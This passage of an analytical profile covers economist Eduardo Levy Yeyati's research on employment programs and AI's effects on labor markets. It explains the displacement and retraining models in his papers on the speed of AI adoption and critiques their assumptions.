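If the control group earns 500 dollars a month and the group offered a place in the program earns 540, the effect is 8 percent. This figure includes everyone offered a place, even those who never attended. If only half attend and attendance raises their earnings by 16 percent, the measured effect is 8 percent. This method avoids comparing motivated participants with everyone else, but it understates what a program does for those who take part.

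| Type of program | Programs | Median effect on earnings | Median effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies and public works | 10 | 16.7% | About 11% |
| Support for the self-employed and very small firms | 24 | 16.5% | 11% |
| Vocational training | 46 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Job-search help | 22 | About zero | 2.6% |

The estimates behind these medians vary widely. Of the 668 estimates, 214 were positive and statistically significant at the 5 percent level, 23 were negative and significant, and the other 431 were not significant. The effects that appeared seem to last, since estimates from after the first year were no weaker than earlier ones.

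The ranking changes when cost is taken into account, and job-search help looks better than it does in the table. Its median cost was 277 dollars per participant, in 2010 dollars adjusted for local prices, while the medians for the other three types were between about 1,500 and 1,750 dollars. Dividing the median employment effect by the median cost gives roughly 0.9 percent per 100 dollars for job-search help and 0.4 percent for vocational training. This calculation is crude because only half of the programs reported their costs.

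The economists also used regressions to look for features that successful programs share. Vocational courses were more likely to show a significant benefit when they paid their trainees or lasted more than a year. Individual follow-up helped in some versions of the analysis. Courses aimed at a particular industry were also more likely to show a significant benefit, but their effects were not larger.

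Programs also did better when the economy was growing. For vocational training, each extra percentage point of growth was associated with a 3 to 4 percentage point higher chance of success. But an earlier review by David Card and colleagues found that programs were more likely to succeed in recessions.

The age results are relevant to the 40-year-old in *Después del Trabajo*. In the main regression, estimates for people over 24 were 19 percentage points less likely to be positive and statistically significant than estimates for all ages. This difference largely disappears when the economists look at the size of effects. Participants were also young, averaging 27.7 years, so the trials can't settle whether retraining works in mid-career.

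People were randomly assigned to each program, but countries did not choose between subsidies and training at random, so the gap between 16.7 and 7.7 percent may reflect where and when the programs ran. Almost half of the programs were pilots or field experiments, which may work less well at national scale. Only 20 took place in Latin America and the Caribbean. One published table also mistakenly gives the same eight numbers for formal employment and for effects after more than a year. Other regressions in the article still support the finding that effects last.

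### When the subject changed

In the April 2026 interview with El Cronista, Levy Yeyati said that he "came in through work", realized that much of what was happening there had to do with technological change, and got more and more involved. His policy posts support this account, since he was preparing labor proposals for Macri in 2016 and 2017, before he published anything substantial on automation.

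His publications fit the account less well. The CV on the Brookings site lists no book or journal article on labor markets before *Después del Trabajo* (2018), whose subtitle already refers to the "fourth industrial revolution". He therefore began publishing on work and technology at the same time. A chapter on the digital revolution and employment in Latin America followed in 2020.

Levy Yeyati kept working on his old subject while he was dean, publishing on exchange rates, investment funds and public debt. He also published on the pandemic, and advised Ethiopia on inflation and Georgia's central bank on reducing its economy's dependence on dollars. His turn to the study of work appears first in his books and policy work, and much less in his journal articles. Of the 54 refereed publications on his CV, only the review of employment programs is about labor markets.

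## Brookings and research on AI and work

In 2024 Levy Yeyati returned to Brookings, where he had held fellowships from 2010 to 2013 and from 2019 to 2022, to lead the Workforce of the Future initiative. It studies how people in insecure, badly paid occupations can move into good jobs. In *Opening paths to good jobs*, an interview Brookings published on his return, he explains that the initiative builds data tools for policymakers. At the time, several US states were using them to plan training and economic development.

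He wanted the tools to steer training toward skills that complement AI, and to be usable in African and Latin American countries with many informal workers. He also wanted to develop learning and employment records, which document a person's courses, skills and past jobs. A trusted record could help informal workers more than formal ones, because informal workers often have no payslips to show a new employer.

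Brookings welcomed Levy Yeyati as a senior fellow in 2024, but its profile now lists him as nonresident, as does the author's note to his 2026 Americas Quarterly article, *Latin America’s Data Center Gold Rush*. Nonresident senior fellow is therefore the better description for late 2026. The magazine's notes on his 2025 articles use both titles, so they don't show when the change happened.

His link to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), where he worked in 2005 and 2006, is less clear. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) lists his affiliation as "Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and IDB", with no job title. The bank published a technical note of his in November 2025 and, in April 2026, its own edition of *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), his paper on the speed of AI adoption. The byline isn't evidence of a staff post, since a research contract would be enough to explain it.

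### What he expects AI to do to work

He returned to the subject of *Después del Trabajo* in *Automatizados*, a 2024 book with Darío Judzik. By then the forecasts had changed. In *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, Levy Yeyati recalls the earlier consensus that automation would replace mid-skilled workers, who would then compete for low-skilled jobs and push down pay in those jobs. Generative AI also competes with workers who do more sophisticated work. In the Brookings interview, he points out that the World Bank judged developing countries the most exposed to replacement in 2016, and that the IMF concluded the opposite in 2024.

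His argument in that interview has four parts:

| Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| AI uses documented knowledge well (numbers, text, images) but can't reproduce practical experience | Education should give more weight to experience and judgment |
| Generative AI competes with the most qualified workers and helps less qualified ones | Pay gaps will narrow, but the labor share will fall |
| Firms will eventually reorganize production around AI | There will be fewer paid hours, though the remaining jobs can be better ones |
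| Most income reaches people through work | Governments should protect labor income until they find another way to distribute income |

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It can fall even as pay becomes more equal, a combination that Levy Yeyati calls the "Robin Hood effect" and describes as a mixed blessing. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which an engineer earns 35 and a clerk 20. If AI cuts the engineer's pay to 25 and leaves the clerk's unchanged, the engineer earns 25 percent more than the clerk instead of 75 percent more. The labor share falls from 55 to 45 percent, and the 10 that the engineer loses goes to the owners of capital.

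If paid hours do fall, protecting labor income will get harder. Governments would then have to discuss income that doesn't come from work, as Levy Yeyati suggested in 2018 when he distinguished losing work from losing income.

His confidence in experience and judgment may not last, because he formed it in 2024 about a technology he described as still in its "exponential phase". Levy Yeyati (2026) discusses the limits of prediction in *La profecía que se devora a sí misma*, a July column for the newspaper La Nación. The column opens with *Devs*, a television series about engineers who build a computer that can simulate any moment of the past or future. He argues that people who promise a perfectly predictable future forget that freedom depends on uncertainty.

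He also warns of a "Turing trap", which he defines as the temptation to cut costs with inferior technology that doesn't raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who introduced the term in 2022, used it for a different problem, in which AI that imitates people becomes a good substitute for them, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Levy Yeyati's definition is closer to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Better AI would ease the problem Levy Yeyati describes but worsen the one Brynjolfsson describes.

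### Does AI narrow pay gaps?

The evidence for the Robin Hood effect is better within occupations than between them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites a field study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, and by more for less experienced and lower-skilled workers. That could narrow pay gaps among people who do the same job, if employers pay for the extra output.

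Montes-Rojas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 14 Latin American countries by Ciaschi and colleagues. It found that educated and formal workers are more exposed to AI, though the differences shrink after adjusting for jobs that AI complements. This supports the premise that AI reaches qualified workers, but AI can help exposed workers as well as replace them. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimate that 2 to 5 percent of the region's jobs face a serious risk of automation, while 8 to 14 percent could become more productive. If educated formal workers get most of those gains, their advantage over other workers could grow.

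Montes-Rojas and colleagues built a model of an economy with formal and informal work, in which only formal firms use imported AI, and simulated a 1 percent fall in the price of AI. When AI replaces formal workers, demand for them weakens and the informal sector absorbs more people, but when AI complements them, formal employment and wages grow. The model can't test the Robin Hood effect directly because it has a single representative household, so there are no rich or poor workers to compare. It does suggest that the effect could fail if formal workers who lose their jobs crowd into informal work and push down pay there, much as the older forecasts expected of middle-skilled workers.

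Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis by E. Peng, which found that since generative AI began to spread, the unemployment gap between US workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 had widened by about 0.6 percentage points, and the wage gap by 1.3 percent. This supports his view that experience stays valuable, but it is awkward for the idea that AI narrows the gap between junior and senior workers.

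### Regulation, DeepSeek and data centers

Much of his recent public writing is about who sets the terms for AI in Latin America. *AI regulation* (Levy Yeyati and Cortesi, 2025) is a primer for the region's lawmakers. In *Regulating AI on Latin America’s Terms*, published in Americas Quarterly, he reduced their approach to questions about a rule's purpose, the risks it covers, its method and the local context. A system that decides on loans needs closer oversight than one that schedules meetings, and a rule that works in a rich country may fail where informal work is common. He favors "sandboxes", in which developers test products under a regulator's supervision.

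In the 2025 IDB note *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, Levy Yeyati argued that smart regulation is a "catalyst" for AI adoption. Three months later, in *Too Fast to Adjust*, he argued that rapid adoption can do permanent damage. The two positions are compatible only if countries prepare their workers as they speed up adoption.

In early 2025, he and Soledad Guilera, who directs Di Tella's program on AI and public policy, wrote about DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model. They argued in *DeepSeek Reveals Latin America's AI Crossroads*, published in Americas Quarterly, that it could help poorer countries build their own applications but might also replace dependence on American firms with dependence on Chinese ones. In *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*, also in Americas Quarterly, he recommended "digital non-alignment", meaning that countries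 should use American and Chinese technology without committing to either power. His example is LatamGPT, a language model led by a Chilean center. Regional institutions control its training data and plans, while American companies and China's Huawei provide its computing.

His data center article, the most concrete of the series, draws on Brookings research that linked about 770 US facilities to county employment. Where companies such as Amazon or Google built large campuses for their own use, jobs in the information sector grew by 22 percent over five to six years. Centers that rent space to distant customers raised local employment far less. Estimates that ignore how fast a county was already growing may exaggerate the job gains threefold. Levy Yeyati therefore wants governments to settle conditions on hiring, training and access to computing before they offer tax breaks.

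### *Too Fast to Adjust*

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, a Di Tella working paper from February, compares economies that eventually automate the same share of tasks at different speeds. Automation follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest halfway and slow again at the end. If $a$ is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, the yearly flow of displaced workers is

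$$\Phi = \bar{\imath}\,\kappa\,a(1-a)$$

Here $\bar{\imath}$ is the share of workers whose tasks AI will eventually take over, 35 percent in the main calibration, and $\kappa$ is the speed of adoption. Automation takes about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level at a speed of 0.36, and about five years at 0.90. The flow peaks at $\bar{\imath}\kappa/4$, so doubling the speed doubles the flow in the worst year without changing the total.

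Displaced workers enter a pool, $U$, and leave it in one of two ways:

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \Phi - (\rho + \mu)U$$

Some retrain and find non-routine jobs, at a yearly rate $\rho$ of 20 percent of the pool. Levy Yeyati uses this rate as his measure of retraining capacity, meaning how quickly a country's training system moves displaced workers into new jobs. Others leave the labor force for good, at a rate $\mu$, which is the paper's measure of discouragement. That rate depends on congestion and wages:

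$$\mu = \max(0,\; 0.02 + 0.12\,q - 0.15\,w), \qquad q = \frac{\Phi}{\rho U}$$

The congestion index $q$ is new arrivals divided by the number of people retraining, and $w$ is the non-routine wage relative to its starting level, which falls as retrained workers compete for a fixed set of tasks. With these numbers, nobody quits at the starting wage until arrivals exceed the number of people retraining by about 8 percent. Without congestion, the wage would have to fall by 87 percent before anyone quit. Congestion is therefore the main reason people quit, and lower wages make them quit sooner.

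| | Slow adoption ($\kappa = 0.15$) | Fast adoption ($\kappa = 1.00$) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement peaks after | 20 years | 3 years |
| Peak displacement per year, share of working-age population | 1.3% | 8.75% |
| Labor force participation in the long run | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Long-run non-routine wage (start = 100) | 79.6 | 84.6 |

Wages end higher under fast adoption because so many people who would have competed for jobs have given up. The pay of people in work therefore doesn't reflect the damage.

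A simple illustration, which is not Levy Yeyati's and uses invented numbers, shows why speed can matter. Firms in a region displace 500 workers, and the region has 100 training places a year. Each year, a fifth of those left without a place quit for good. If firms spread the layoffs evenly over five years, everyone gets a place and nobody quits. If they lay everyone off within two years, about 107 people quit:

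| Year | Newly displaced | In line | Trained | Quit | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 250 | 370 | 100 | 54 | 216 |
| 3 | 0 | 216 | 100 | 23 | 93 |
| 4 | 0 | 93 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

### Why firms move too quickly

A firm that automates compares its own productivity gain with its own costs. It ignores the extra congestion its former employees create for other displaced workers, the lower wages that follow, and the permanence of the exits. Levy Yeyati instead measures the benefit to society as a whole:

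$$W(\kappa) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\left[Y - \chi_U U - \chi_D D\right]dt$$

Output $Y$ counts in favor of faster adoption. Unemployment $U$ and the number of people who have quit, $D$, count against it, with weights of 0.30 and 1.50, and $\beta$ discounts the future by 4 percent a year. Faster adoption brings output forward, but each further increase in speed gains less, while the harm from unemployment and quitting keeps rising. The best speed in the calibration is 0.36.

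Better training raises the best speed of adoption because it makes faster adoption less harmful. In the invented example, increasing training places from 100 to 150 a year would cut the number of people who quit under the two-year schedule from 107 to 56. Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should build up training before displacement peaks and then let adoption accelerate. That may be difficult, since vocational courses had only modest effects in his own review of employment programs.

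### How far to trust the result

The result depends on the link between congestion, wages and quitting. If people quit at a constant 5 percent a year and retrained at 20 percent a year, one in five would eventually quit whether displacement took three years or twenty. Levy Yeyati hasn't yet estimated how strongly congestion affects quitting, and proposes to infer it from differences between countries.

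The paper also describes training capacity as finite, but its equations have no fixed limit on places. The number of people who retrain is $\rho U$, which grows with the pool. A worker who never quits waits five years on average, however many others are in line. The congestion index is highest at the start, when the pool is almost empty, so it captures a sudden surge of layoffs better than a long line. In *Too Old to Adjust*, he acknowledges that the index does not necessarily rise with unemployment.

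The paper doesn't establish that firms are adopting AI too quickly in practice. In its calibration notes, Levy Yeyati sets the penalty for permanent exit to match the gap between the market speed and the best speed, so the size of that gap is partly an input to the model. He calls the market speed in his charts, 0.90, illustrative, and it is well above the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that he takes from surveys of AI adoption. The best speed, 0.36, falls inside that range, so actual adoption could be slightly too slow.

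Several changes to the model would weaken the case for slowing down. New kinds of work would absorb retrained workers, and in an extension of the model, faster task creation raises the best speed. Productivity gains would support wages, and he concedes that leaving them out overstates the case for intervention. Firms could also retrain their own staff, who would never join the line.

The model also assumes that people who quit never return, with informal work as one example of what they do instead. This fits Latin America poorly, where a clerk who loses a formal job and starts selling food on the street is still working. A version for Argentina would need to treat informal work separately, as Montes-Rojas and colleagues do. It might show fewer people leaving the labor force and more working in bad jobs.

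### *Too Old to Adjust*

In this sequel, Levy Yeyati divides displaced workers into young and old. Older workers retrain at 60 percent of the younger workers' rate, which implies an average wait of about eight years instead of five for those who never quit. They are also more likely to quit. An older pool therefore produces more permanent exits at the same speed of adoption, and the best speed is lower. Congestion widens the gap between the age groups.

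The direction of this result is clearer than its size. Levy Yeyati gives a best speed of about 0.28 when 55 percent of the pool is young and 0.263 when 75 percent is young, although by his argument the second number should be higher. One of his charts puts it at 0.35. Part of the drop from 0.36 in the first paper also comes from his value judgment that an older worker's exit has one and a half times the social cost of a younger worker's.

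The model is compatible with Peng's finding that AI has hurt younger workers first. Young people may lose more jobs early on, while older people find it harder to recover from each job loss and so make up more of those who never return to work. Levy Yeyati also considers whether an aging country should automate before its workforce gets older. To meet his sufficient condition for doing so, the young share of the pool would have to shrink by about 57 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in his average scenario for rich countries.

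He concludes that training capacity is worth more in an aging country because it prevents exits that he counts as especially costly, even though each older trainee is less likely to finish. Such countries will also have less money for training. He cites an OECD projection that age-related spending in the average member country will rise by more than 6 percentage points of GDP by 2060.
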